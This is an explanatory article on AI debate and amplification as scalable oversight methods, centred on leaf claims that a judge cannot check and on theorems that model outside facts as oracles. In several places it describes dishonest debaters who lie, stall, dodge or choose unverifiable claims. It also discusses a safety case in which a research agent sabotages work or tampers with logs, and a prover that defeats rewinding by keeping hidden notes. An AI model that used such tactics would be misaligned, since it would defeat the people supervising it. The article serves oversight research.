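# How AI debate and amplification handle factual claims that the judge cannot check

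## What is a leaf claim, and why can the judge not check some of them?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI systems argue against each other over a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

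Developers can train an AI system by having people rate what it does, but this works only as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Someone who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still see whether the robot did one. In other tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for any human to spot. To address this, Irving and colleagues proposed training a second system to point out the flaw and letting the first system dispute the criticism, with the two continuing until the disagreement is small enough for a person to decide.

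The outcome then depends on that last small disagreement. The judge can settle a disagreement about a step of arithmetic by working it out, but cannot determine the reading on a gauge in another city by reasoning alone.

### The debate game

The basic game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
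4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge also needs an instruction on what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debates serve mainly as training. Once a system has learned to give answers that survive attack, it can answer without a debate. People don't need to judge every training debate, since developers can train a model to predict the human verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explicitly distinguishes this game from "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a question and then vote.

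The zero-sum reward gives Bob a reason to find the error in Alice's answer. Irving and colleagues considered paying both debaters when both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then collude on false statements that sound consistent. Each debater chooses which answer to defend, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues hope that honesty is the best strategy. This depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiment can show whether it holds in any particular setting.

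"AI safety via debate" first illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, since the judge felt sure of Bali before the passport came up. A debater also may not change the subject. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she should lose, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line through all the arguments anyone could make, which keeps it short.

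Narrowing works most cleanly in mathematics. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a huge number, and Bob disagrees. Alice must then give the count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half again and repeat until they reach a single number, which takes about thirty splits for a range of a billion. The judge could not have counted the primes, but only has to check the sums and test whether one number is prime.

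Free conversation does not reliably narrow the dispute. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people played the debaters and argued over tricky physics problems. The dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered the talk away from the weak part of their case, so the team imposed a structure. In each round, both sides back their position with two to four short claims and then object to the other side's claims. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the only topic of the next round. When no challenged objection remains, or the debaters reach the round limit, the judge rules on the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

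In their worked example, the dishonest debater says that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest one says eight. In the next round they dispute whether there are five primes up to 10 or four. In the last round they dispute whether there are two primes above 5 and up to 10, or only one. The judge can check the numbers from 6 to 10 by hand and find that only 7 is prime.

That last claim is a leaf claim, the smallest claim to which a debate reduces a dispute and the one that somebody must settle directly. The term comes from picturing an argument as a tree, with the main answer at the root and supporting claims branching off it. Beth Barnes, in an interview with Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, described one debater as holding this tree in its head while the other walks down it looking for a faulty leaf. If a strong opponent still ends at a sound leaf, the judge has some evidence that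 the branches nobody visited are sound too.

A debate can also fail to reach a leaf. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could postpone the end indefinitely by repeatedly returning to the same question. To address this, they deducted a small part of a debater's score whenever that debater chose where the argument went next.

### Amplification and HCH

In amplification, a person who cannot answer a question breaks it into subquestions, copies of an AI assistant answer those, and the person combines their answers. The developers train the assistant on the result, and the improved assistant helps with the next round. Barnes also used the vacation question for amplification, with one copy looking up the price of flights, another the climate of each place, and a third the travel restrictions. A first model learns to imitate a person doing such small tasks.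 A second learns to imitate a person who has the first model's help, which amounts to imitating a tree two levels deep, and each further round adds depth. Irving and colleagues expected that debate and amplification could, in theory, answer about equally hard questions. In practice, a debate follows one path down the tree, while amplification needs answers throughout it.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised version of the same tree. Pace's *Humans Consulting HCH* quotes Paul Christiano's original definition, in which Hugh has a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The leaves are the questions that some copy answers without asking for help. However many copies there are, they have only Hugh's knowledge unless some of them can look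 things up.

### Claims that the transcript can settle, and claims that it cannot

Some leaves need nothing beyond the text of the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field that the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to a short chain of statements about "functors", objects from a branch of mathematics called category theory:

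1. A certain functor, called "free", leads from sets to groups, and it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor that leads from sets to groups.

Both debaters accept the first three, but Alice denies the fourth. A judge who knows some basic mathematics, but not what a functor is, can see that the fourth follows from the others and so can rule against Alice. Irving and colleagues admit that readers may feel uneasy about this, and ask whether people are any good at checking logic in words they do not understand and whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. These worries are about the judge's skill, since everything the judge needs is on the page.

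An external claim is a leaf claim whose truth depends on a fact outside the transcript. One example, from Irving and colleagues' vacation debate, is the claim that expedited passport service takes two weeks. The judge would have to already know how long the service takes or telephone the passport office.

The functor example also shows why most outside facts cause no trouble. The judge never had to check the first three statements, because the debaters agreed on them. Under the rule that Barnes and colleagues use, the judge assumes that at least one debater is honest and takes as true whatever both accept. A fact about the world becomes a leaf only when a debater disputes it. But the dishonest debater can choose what to dispute, and has good reason to pick a claim that the judge cannot check.

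Theoretical work often uses an oracle for this step, a black box that returns an answer when an algorithm queries it. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the oracle represents a human's judgement on a particular question. In the protocol of *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), one debater can stop the game at any claim by the other, and a verifier then rules on that claim using the oracle.

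Some questions come with more material than a judge could ever take in. In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues give the example of asking whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation, a theory about the early universe. They let the debaters show the judge small pieces of such material, on condition that the pieces cannot be lies. Without that guarantee, they say, debate is useless even for a coin flip, because arguing over heads or tails is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

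In the coin flip example, Alice says heads, Bob says tails, and each claims to have watched the coin land. Both can give equally detailed stories without contradicting themselves, so cross-questioning reveals nothing and the judge is left with even odds. Training on such debates is worse than useless, because the liar is rewarded about half the time, and more often if the liar tells the better story. Making the debaters more capable does not help, because the judge still cannot see the coin.

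A judge can sometimes settle a debate by checking a very small piece of evidence. In a game built by Irving and colleagues, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters may say anything, but each may reveal one pixel to the judge and cannot lie about that pixel. Suppose Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and whoever is telling the truth can reveal it. Usually neither has to. If Alice misstates a colour, Bob can reveal the pixel and win, so when he doesn't, the judge can believe her. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game as long as the players knew how to play, but they had played it only informally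 and left formal experiments for later. The game's software also guarantees that a revealed pixel is accurate, whereas judges outside the game often have no check that is both easy and reliable.

One way to deal with claims the judge cannot check is to limit the outside facts a debate can rely on. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where an AI model supplies the training reward for mathematics problems, does this in its instructions to the judge. Nobody has a search engine, a calculator or code. A solution may use standard undergraduate facts, but if it relies on an advanced theorem or paper without proving the result in full, the judge must mark it wrong, because the debater may be citing something that does not exist. This rule is reasonable in mathematics, where a proof can always replace a citation. It would work badly for a question about a bridge or a drug, where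 the evidence consists of measurements that no proof can replace.

Barnes and colleagues chose questions that debaters could answer from understanding, without outside facts. One question, about the odd behaviour of slinkies (coiled spring toys), caused trouble. Videos showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. They dropped questions of this type, saying that they did not expect debate to work when a debater's whole case is "I don't know why, but I have evidence". That was sensible for an experiment on reasoning, but it means we can learn little from their results about external claims, and a good deal of expert knowledge consists of claims supported by evidence without a known explanation.

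### The person from 1800

A judge may be unable to check a claim because they lack access to the fact or the background to understand it. One critic of debate illustrated the second problem with a time traveller who must convince a randomly chosen person from 1800 that he played Fortnite, an online video game, before his trip. An opponent with the same modern knowledge argues that he did not. The traveller has to explain electricity, computers and the internet, and the person from 1800 can verify almost none of what he says.

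The critic later gave up much of the argument, after a reply that the judge need not fully understand electricity. The judge only has to find the traveller's account more plausible than the opponent's, and an opponent who denies that electricity exists must defend that denial against someone who will point out its flaws. The reply is a good one for the background knowledge, because patient explanation, perhaps with a few demonstrations, could convince a person from 1800 that such a game is possible.

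But the question was whether the traveller played it that day. A judge who has accepted every word about computers still can't tell, just as they couldn't tell how an unseen coin had landed. Explanation can close a gap in background knowledge, but a missing fact calls for some kind of access to the world. Real disputes involve both obstacles, and experiments may too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), with 507 human participants across five experiments, used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that call for expertise in the field.

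### What would settle an external claim

External claims differ in what it would take to settle them. In an invented example, a city is choosing a coating for a steel bridge, and two debaters dispute whether the coating will keep the steel sound for twenty years. Alice says it will. She cites an old ten-year trial and says that, according to the test report in the manufacturer's archive, rust covered 2 per cent of the test panel at the end. Bob says the figure in the report is 12 per cent. Alice also says the formula has not changed since the trial, relying on the word of a chemist at the manufacturer. Bob says a fresh sample would fail a six-week corrosion test. Alice says it would pass, but nobody has run the test. Whether the coating keeps the steel sound for twenty years will only be known at the end of that time.

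The judge can check very little here from the transcript alone. They can confirm that 2 per cent in ten years, at a steady rate, makes 4 per cent in twenty, but not that rust spreads at a steady rate, because that depends on facts about steel.

| What would settle the claim | The leaf in the bridge dispute | What stands in the judge's way |
|---|---|---|
| A look at a document | The figure in the archived test report | The judge does not have the report, and a debater's copy could be a forgery |
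| A costly test | The result of the six-week corrosion test | Somebody must pay for the test, run it properly and report it honestly |
| A wait | Whether the steel is sound after twenty years | The city needs its answer now |
| The word of a witness | The chemist's statement that the formula is unchanged | The chemist may be mistaken, or may have an interest in the sale |
| Nothing available | None in this dispute; an unrecorded coin flip is the plain case | No evidence survives |

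A claim's place in this table can change, because it depends on what the judge has access to. If the archive has kept a tin of the old coating, a laboratory can compare it with the new one, and the judge no longer has to take the chemist's word. If the archive burns down, the figure in the report survives only in the memory of the engineer who wrote it, and the judge has to rely on the engineer's testimony instead of looking the figure up. Once the engineer dies, the judge may be no more able to check the figure than the coin.

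The rows are also related. A coating that fails after six weeks in a corrosion chamber probably won't last twenty years on a bridge, so the test would give the judge some evidence about the outcome long before the twenty years are up. That evidence would not be conclusive, because a coating can pass the test and still peel in its fifteenth winter.

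## What do the theorems about debate assume about facts from the world?

In the theorems about debate, the judge is an algorithm instead of a human, which makes it possible to prove what a debate could settle if both debaters played perfectly. The original result, from Irving and colleagues in 2018, is that debate with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for what is feasible. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on turns. Deciding a problem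 means answering every question of that kind correctly. Optimal play means that neither debater ever overlooks a better statement.

The proof starts with short debates and adds turns. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to work out. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a giant sudoku has a solution. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply, and each further turn adds another such layer. Every PSPACE problem can be written in this layered form, with a number of layers that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since they do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

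The judge in this proof receives only the question and the debaters' statements. That is enough to judge a Go position, because the rules and the position contain everything that matters, but not to check the reading on a gauge in another city. Irving and colleagues also cover physical processes by having the debaters narrow a dispute about a long simulation to one step, but their method works only if each step has a single definite outcome.

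### Bringing in the world through an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the debaters and the judge consult an oracle, a function that takes a string of bits and returns yes or no in one step. A computer following fixed instructions, which in practice would be a plan written in ordinary language, can consult the oracle at any point. The oracle stands for human judgement and any other outside input, including search results, camera and sensor observations and the output of other software. When its answers vary at random, it also covers what the paper calls "responses from nature", such as real-world data.

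When the judge consults the oracle during training, a real person answers, but a debater predicts the answer from what it learned in pre-training or earlier debates. Only the judge's queries use human time, so the method is worthwhile if the judge needs few of them. After training, nobody consults the oracle, and users trust Alice's output as long as Bob does not point out a flaw. If the answer depends on today's gauge reading, Bob can protect users only to the extent that he knows that reading.

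Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their debates doubly efficient because they limit the computation needed by both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does not need much more than it takes to solve the problem, whereas the 2018 theorem allowed it an unlimited amount. The judge needs far less, and the dishonest debater may use an unlimited amount.

### Why a single prover is not enough

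Complexity theory already had methods for checking a powerful but untrusted machine, and they need only one such machine, called the prover. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, and can almost never convince it of a wrong one. This result is called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof. The PCP theorem, on probabilistically checkable proofs, shows that anyone can re-encode a written proof so that a checker who reads three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing if it is wrong.

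Both results can fail once the computation consults an oracle. The usual proofs encode the computation as algebraic equations so that one false step shows up almost everywhere in the encoding. This requires knowing how each step works. An oracle gives answers without showing how it reached them, so there is nothing to turn into equations.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan to explain why no better method can close the gap in general. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, a verifier whose only help is an untrusted prover has to check them all.

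Suppose a pipeline has 100,000 welds and is safe only if all of them are sound. An X-ray of a weld serves as the oracle. A contractor reports that every weld is sound, but one is cracked. An inspector who X-rays 1,000 welds at random has a one per cent chance of finding the crack. A rival who also knows the state of the welds and gains by exposing the contractor would name the cracked weld, so the inspector would need only one X-ray. If all the welds were sound, the rival could only name a sound one, and the X-ray would show that the accusation was false.

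The second debater points the inspector to one weld, so the inspector doesn't have to search for it, but the inspector still has to X-ray that weld and trust the picture.

In complexity theory, a result "relativizes" if it holds for every oracle. Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because nobody can write out human judgement or the contents of the web as a formula. The 2018 theorem about debate relativizes, but IP = PSPACE does not.

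### Checking one step of a long record

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a very short protocol to check a computation whose oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice claims that the computation outputs yes, and Bob denies it.

1. Alice writes out the whole record of the computation, including every answer that she says the oracle would give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
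3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that one step. If the step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks the oracle once. Alice wins if the step is right.

If the computation ends in yes, Alice can write the true record, and any step Bob names will pass. If it ends in no, a record that ends in yes must contain a step that does not follow from the entries before it, and Bob can find that step by running the computation himself. The honest side therefore always wins, and the judge consults the oracle at most once, however long the record is.

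The protocol uses cross-examination, an addition to debate that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. The debaters and the judge may question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, and the judge may read selected parts of the record. Developers can do this with a language model by running it several times, or by deleting earlier messages before the next question. For debate without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a protocol in which Alice and Bob repeatedly halve the computation, much as they did when counting primes. This protocol also needs only a fixed number of oracle queries, but the judge has to read snapshots of the computer's entire memory.

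In this protocol, an external claim is one line of Alice's record, such as "the oracle returns 14 for the gauge reading". If Bob challenges that line, the judge queries the oracle and gets the reading. The theorem thus shows how to reduce a long dispute to one external claim with little work, but the protocol then settles that claim by querying an oracle that already has the answer.

### When the answers vary

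Two people may disagree on whether a contract clause is fair, and two measurements of the same thing will differ slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for an oracle that answers at random. It answers yes to a given question with some fixed probability, and each answer is an independent draw, even when the question is repeated.

Small lies are dangerous here because they can add up. If the pipeline in the earlier example has 1,000 welds, the oracle might always call each one sound. If Alice then lowers the probability for each weld from 1 to 0.999, no single entry looks wrong, but the chance that all 1,000 come out sound drops from 100 to about 37 per cent.

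The theorem therefore applies only to computations that are "K-Lipschitz". This means that replacing the oracle with a slightly different one changes the probability of a final yes by less than K times the largest change in the probability of any single answer. In symbols, where M is the computation, x its input, O the oracle, O′ any other oracle and z a question to it:

largest |P(M says yes to x using O) − P(M says yes to x using O′)| < K × largest |P(O says yes to z) − P(O′ says yes to z)|

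The maximum is over all inputs x on the left and all questions z on the right. A procedure that asks one question and repeats the answer has a K of about 1. A procedure that takes T steps can have a K as large as roughly T.

The debate then runs through the computation step by step. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1, given the record so far.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another.
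3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and otherwise 0.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice has misstated the probability.

The sum in the third step is evenly spread as long as one of the two debaters picked a number at random, so neither can rig the draw alone. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict. If he does stop it, the judge puts the disputed question to the oracle r times and compares the share of yes answers with the probability that Alice gave. Alice loses if the difference is at least 1/(4d), where

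d = 150K (rounded up) and r = 192 × d² × log 100.

For K = 1, d is 150, so r is 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 19.9 million draws. The judge would have to ask the same question about 20 million times to settle one disputed step, and about 2 billion times for K = 10.

These constants were chosen to make a chain of inequalities in the proof work, and they are not an estimate of how many raters a developer would have to hire. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and their Lean version has different constants. The theorem's important result is that r does not grow with the length of the computation, provided that K stays fixed. With the constants as printed, though, the judge saves queries only on computations that would otherwise need more than 20 million.

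The guarantee is also weaker than in the case without randomness. Alice wins at least three times in five when the right answer is yes, and at most two times in five when it is no. Repeating the debate and going with the majority makes the result more reliable. If each debate gives the right answer three times in five, the majority of a hundred independent debates would be right about 97 per cent of the time.

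### The caffeine example

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a researcher who wants to combine the existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan:

- Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
- Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws.
- Keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
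- Combine the results with a standard statistical model, called a random effects model.
- Measure why the studies differ.

The plan is the computation, and the oracle decides whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice carries out the plan and lists everything relevant to each step, such as the passages that explain why she included a study. Bob checks her steps.

Suppose Alice leaves out one study and says a human would find a clear flaw in it with probability three quarters. Bob stops the debate there, and human raters check the study for such a flaw. If close to three quarters of them find one, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins. With K = 1 and the constants above, "close" means within a sixth of a percentage point, or between about 74.8 and 75.2 per cent.

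The raters judge whether the study has a flaw, not whether the students existed or drank the coffee. If a trial describes its methods impeccably but its author made up the exam scores, most raters will find no flaw in it. Alice can honestly predict this, and Bob has no reason to stop her. The fraudulent study then goes into the analysis even though both debaters play exactly as the theorem prescribes.

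If Bob knew about the fraud, the protocol would give him no way to use that knowledge. Stopping the debate sends the disputed question and the entries it depends on to the oracle, and Bob cannot add evidence. The researcher could add a line to the plan that excludes studies with invented data, but the raters would still decide from the same text.

So the theorem gives the researcher the analysis they asked for, the one a very patient person would have produced by following the plan and asking raters at every step. That analysis may still be wrong about whether caffeine helps students learn if the procedure doesn't reliably lead to true conclusions.

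Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case in which the researcher only asks the question, and Alice must write and justify the plan herself. The instructions then tell the computer to check that each step of her plan is clearly correct, and to carry it out. This case depends even more on the raters, because they also judge whether the plan is good.

### What the oracle has to be like

The theorems depend on the honest debater being able to predict the oracle. In the formal model, debaters can query it directly, and with a random oracle Alice does so more than 20 million times at every step. In practice she has to predict its answers, and for K = 1 the proof requires her predictions to be accurate to within about a twelfth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they leave open whether a debater with an approximately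 correct oracle would be enough.

A model trained on a vast amount of human writing already knows a lot about how people judge things, which is a reason for optimism about human judgement. That reason does not apply to the reading on a gauge or the contents of an archived report. If Alice has never seen the report, she cannot supply a figure from it, however capable she is. If only the dishonest debater has seen it, the honest one cannot tell which step to challenge.

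The theorem for random oracles also requires that someone can ask the same question again and get an independent answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* keeps this requirement in its account of the same protocol, where the judge makes r independent queries after Bob stops the debate. This works for opinions, because there are many people to ask, but not for a one-off event. Suppose Alice gives a 30 per cent chance that a river will flood a particular town this spring, and Bob stops the debate. The judge can observe only one spring, so the share of yes answers is either 0 or 1, and neither is close to 0.3. Alice loses under the protocol's test even if 30 per cent was exactly right, and so does anyone else who gives an honest forecast between the extremes.

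The judge could instead ask many hydrologists whether the town will flood. That makes the question repeatable, but the debate would then be about what hydrologists think. Their answers also would not be fully independent, because hydrologists rely on much the same data and models.

A one-off event that left a reliable record is much easier to handle, because the theorem for oracles that always give the same answer applies. If a camera filmed the coin landing, one look at the film shows the result, and no repetition is needed. The hard cases are future events and past events with no surviving record.

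Finally, the oracle has to be right. Inside the theorem it cannot be wrong, because the theorem defines the correct answer as whatever the computation returns when it uses that oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible, and that developers usually train a model to imitate it from a limited number of samples, which adds further errors. Allowing the oracle's answers to be random deals with some of this, because mistakes in different directions partly cancel out. The paper leaves open the problem of an oracle that is consistently wrong on some questions. A wrong answer matters only if the verdict depends on it, and how much the verdict depends on any single answer varies between computations.

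The bridge dispute from the previous section shows how different external claims fare:

| External claim | Can the honest debater predict the answer? | Can the judge ask again independently? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rust figure in the archived report | Only if it has seen the report | Not needed, since the page always reads the same | If the report is genuine and the trial was sound |
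| The result of a six-week corrosion test | Roughly, from the chemistry | Yes, on fresh panels, at six weeks and a fee each time | If the laboratory is competent and honest |
| Whether the steel is sound after twenty years | Roughly | No, there is one bridge | Yes, but it comes twenty years late |
| The chemist's word that the formula is unchanged | It may predict what the chemist will say | No, the chemist will repeat the same answer | If the chemist knows and is honest |
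| How an unseen coin landed | No better than chance | No, further tosses are different events | There is no oracle to ask |

Only the corrosion test comes close to the theorem's random oracle, and running 20 million corrosion tests is not feasible. The archived report comes closest to the oracle that always gives the same answer, but only if someone has already established that the report is genuine.

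### "Good human input" in a safety case

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to work out what it would take to rely on debate in practice. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Here, an AI company uses an AI agent to do research on AI, and the main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results. Developers train the agent through debate, and the argument is that doing well in debate makes it mostly honest.

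One of the safety case's main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human answers, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough across the range of questions that reach human judges. This is weaker than assuming that the oracle is right, because it applies only to the questions judges will actually face and allows some errors. It can allow them because the rest of the safety case has to show that a small rate of mistakes cannot cause a disaster.

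Buhl and colleagues make the assumption easier to satisfy by restricting which questions people may ask. They allow conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude those that involve value judgements, because they expect humans to be less systematically biased on the remaining questions. This removes one source of error but doesn't help with external claims. It may even increase their share, since the answer to an empirical question in AI research often depends on the outcome of an experiment.

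In the sketch's setting, the agent runs those experiments itself. Developers send a question to a copy of the agent in an offline data centre. The copy works for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. If a debate about that paper depends on whether a run really gave the reported score, a human who has only the paper cannot tell. "Good human input" then has to include access to the logs and some reason to believe that the agent did not tamper with them. The sketch states the assumption without saying how to meet it for such claims, and expresses doubt that anyone could currently make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

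The theorems also assume a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find in a reasonable time. They rely on a protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), in which one debater breaks an argument into subclaims and the other gives a probability for each. The protocol returns an answer only if small changes in those probabilities would not change the result. This protects against obfuscated arguments, but it does not help with a simple claim about a fact that nobody in the debate can see.

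### How many checks the judge needs

The number of times a judge checks facts in the world matters if each check takes a lot of effort. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge has to read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. They show that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those for which this number is proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of advice that depends only on the question's length.

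Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues again use cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in the computation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes as many bits as are needed to number the operations, and then three more bits, the disputed result and its two inputs. That is about 23 bits for a computation of a million operations and about 43 for a trillion. They give a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. They also prove that no judge can do much better on questions where every bit of the input matters, even a judge who picks bits at random.

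These numbers measure how little of an argument a judge has to read, but not how hard each bit is to read. The count treats every bit of the input as equally easy to look up and certain to be accurate, so reading the result of a six-week test would count as one query, the same as reading a letter on a page. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The list of open problems includes how the count changes when some of the queries go to an oracle for human values.

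### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues object that debate relies on two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. Defenders of debate can reply that the theorems do not assume honesty, since they show that the honest strategy wins whatever the opponent does, so a debater in training has a reason to adopt it. But the theorems do not show that training will find that strategy, so the objection still matters in practice.

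*How to Avoid Debate* proposes a single prover instead, for robust computations. A computation is robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. For example, checking whether most of 100,000 welds are sound is robust if 90 per cent of them are. Checking whether all of them are sound is not robust, because one wrong answer can change the result.

In one version, the prover lists every question to the oracle with its answer and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list, so that the prover cannot change it later. The prover then proves, using standard cryptography, that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed answers are right. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, or 200 if ε is one per cent, and puts those questions to the oracle itself. If more than one per cent of the answers are false, the chance that all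 200 checks miss them is about 13 per cent, and repeating the procedure reduces it. If fewer are false, the result is still right because the computation is robust.

Chen and colleagues have another method that needs only one oracle query and no robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from sums and products. The verifier queries the oracle at a random point, which usually doesn't correspond to any real question. A database can be extended mathematically to answer such queries, but a thermometer or a witness cannot.

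In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make the method for robust computations more efficient by using a developer's ability to save and restore an AI system's state. The verifier asks the prover about one entry, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The prover does not know what it has already been asked, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. The method needs no cryptography.

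Guan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4 per cent of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many different sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. In the largest runs it consulted the classifier 2^26 times, or about 67 million, whereas the verifier needed a median of 80 queries. The median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size because it depends on how robust the vote is. Overturning the vote would have required changing about 30 per cent of the answers. The 50 test images had been chosen because the vote on them was correct and reasonably robust. The protocol verifies the classifier's majority guess, which could be the wrong digit on another image.

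Debate still covers cases that the single-prover methods do not. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that a debate whose honest opponent is efficient can be turned into a single-prover argument with the same guarantees. Presumably the verifier then does the opponent's work itself, including all the oracle queries that the opponent would have let it avoid.

Guan and colleagues point out that the guarantee from rewinding fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the verifier does not reset. An AI system with internet access has many such places. They also define an oracle as a fixed function, whose answer to one question does not depend on earlier questions. Some measurements do depend on earlier ones. If the archive holds a single tin of the old bridge coating, testing it uses it up, and restoring the AI system to its earlier state does not replace the coating.

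Robustness itself is the larger restriction. A computation is robust only if no single answer from the oracle can change its result, so these methods don't cover disputes that depend on one external claim. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption because human judgement is so error-prone that a result which depends on a few answers would not mean much, and because one can often create redundancy by asking several people. For facts about the world, creating redundancy is often impossible. The choice of coating may depend on whether one report gives 2 per cent or 12, and ten copies of that report provide no more evidence than one.

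## How far can one false fact, or a one-sided choice of true facts, mislead the verdict?

The effect of a false leaf claim on the verdict depends on how the argument combines its leaves. One false X-ray can reverse a verdict that requires every weld in a pipeline to be sound, but it usually can't reverse one that requires only most of them to be sound.

A smaller share of errors can reverse the verdict when an argument has more layers. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. Wrong answers on 17 of those would bring the count down to 49 and reverse the result. Now suppose that whether each paper supports the claim depends on a vote among 99 further items, split the same way. Seventeen wrong items under each of 17 papers are then enough, which is 289 of 9,801 items, or about 3 per cent. With a third layer the figure falls to about 0.5 per cent. Random errors would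 almost never fall in this pattern, but a dishonest debater can choose where to put them.

### Penalising fragile arguments

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen turn this observation into a rule. In their example, Alice claims that a statistical assumption in her social science paper is justified. The judge would accept this if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported the assumption, so each leaf is a statement that one particular paper is correct and supports it.

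Alice claims that most of the papers support a conclusion, and she says that two thirds of them do. If her claim is false, at most half of them do, so she has mislabelled at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one paper at random from her two thirds. The chance that it is mislabelled is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4. If he repeats this ten times, the chance of missing every time is less than 6 per cent.

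If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false label could reverse the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random would find it only one time in 50, and Bob could be sure of finding it only by checking them all. The protocol lets him show that the argument is too sensitive rather than search for the false label. Alice then loses at once, even if exactly 50 papers do support her. This rule, like the robustness requirement, exists because human judgement is error-prone.

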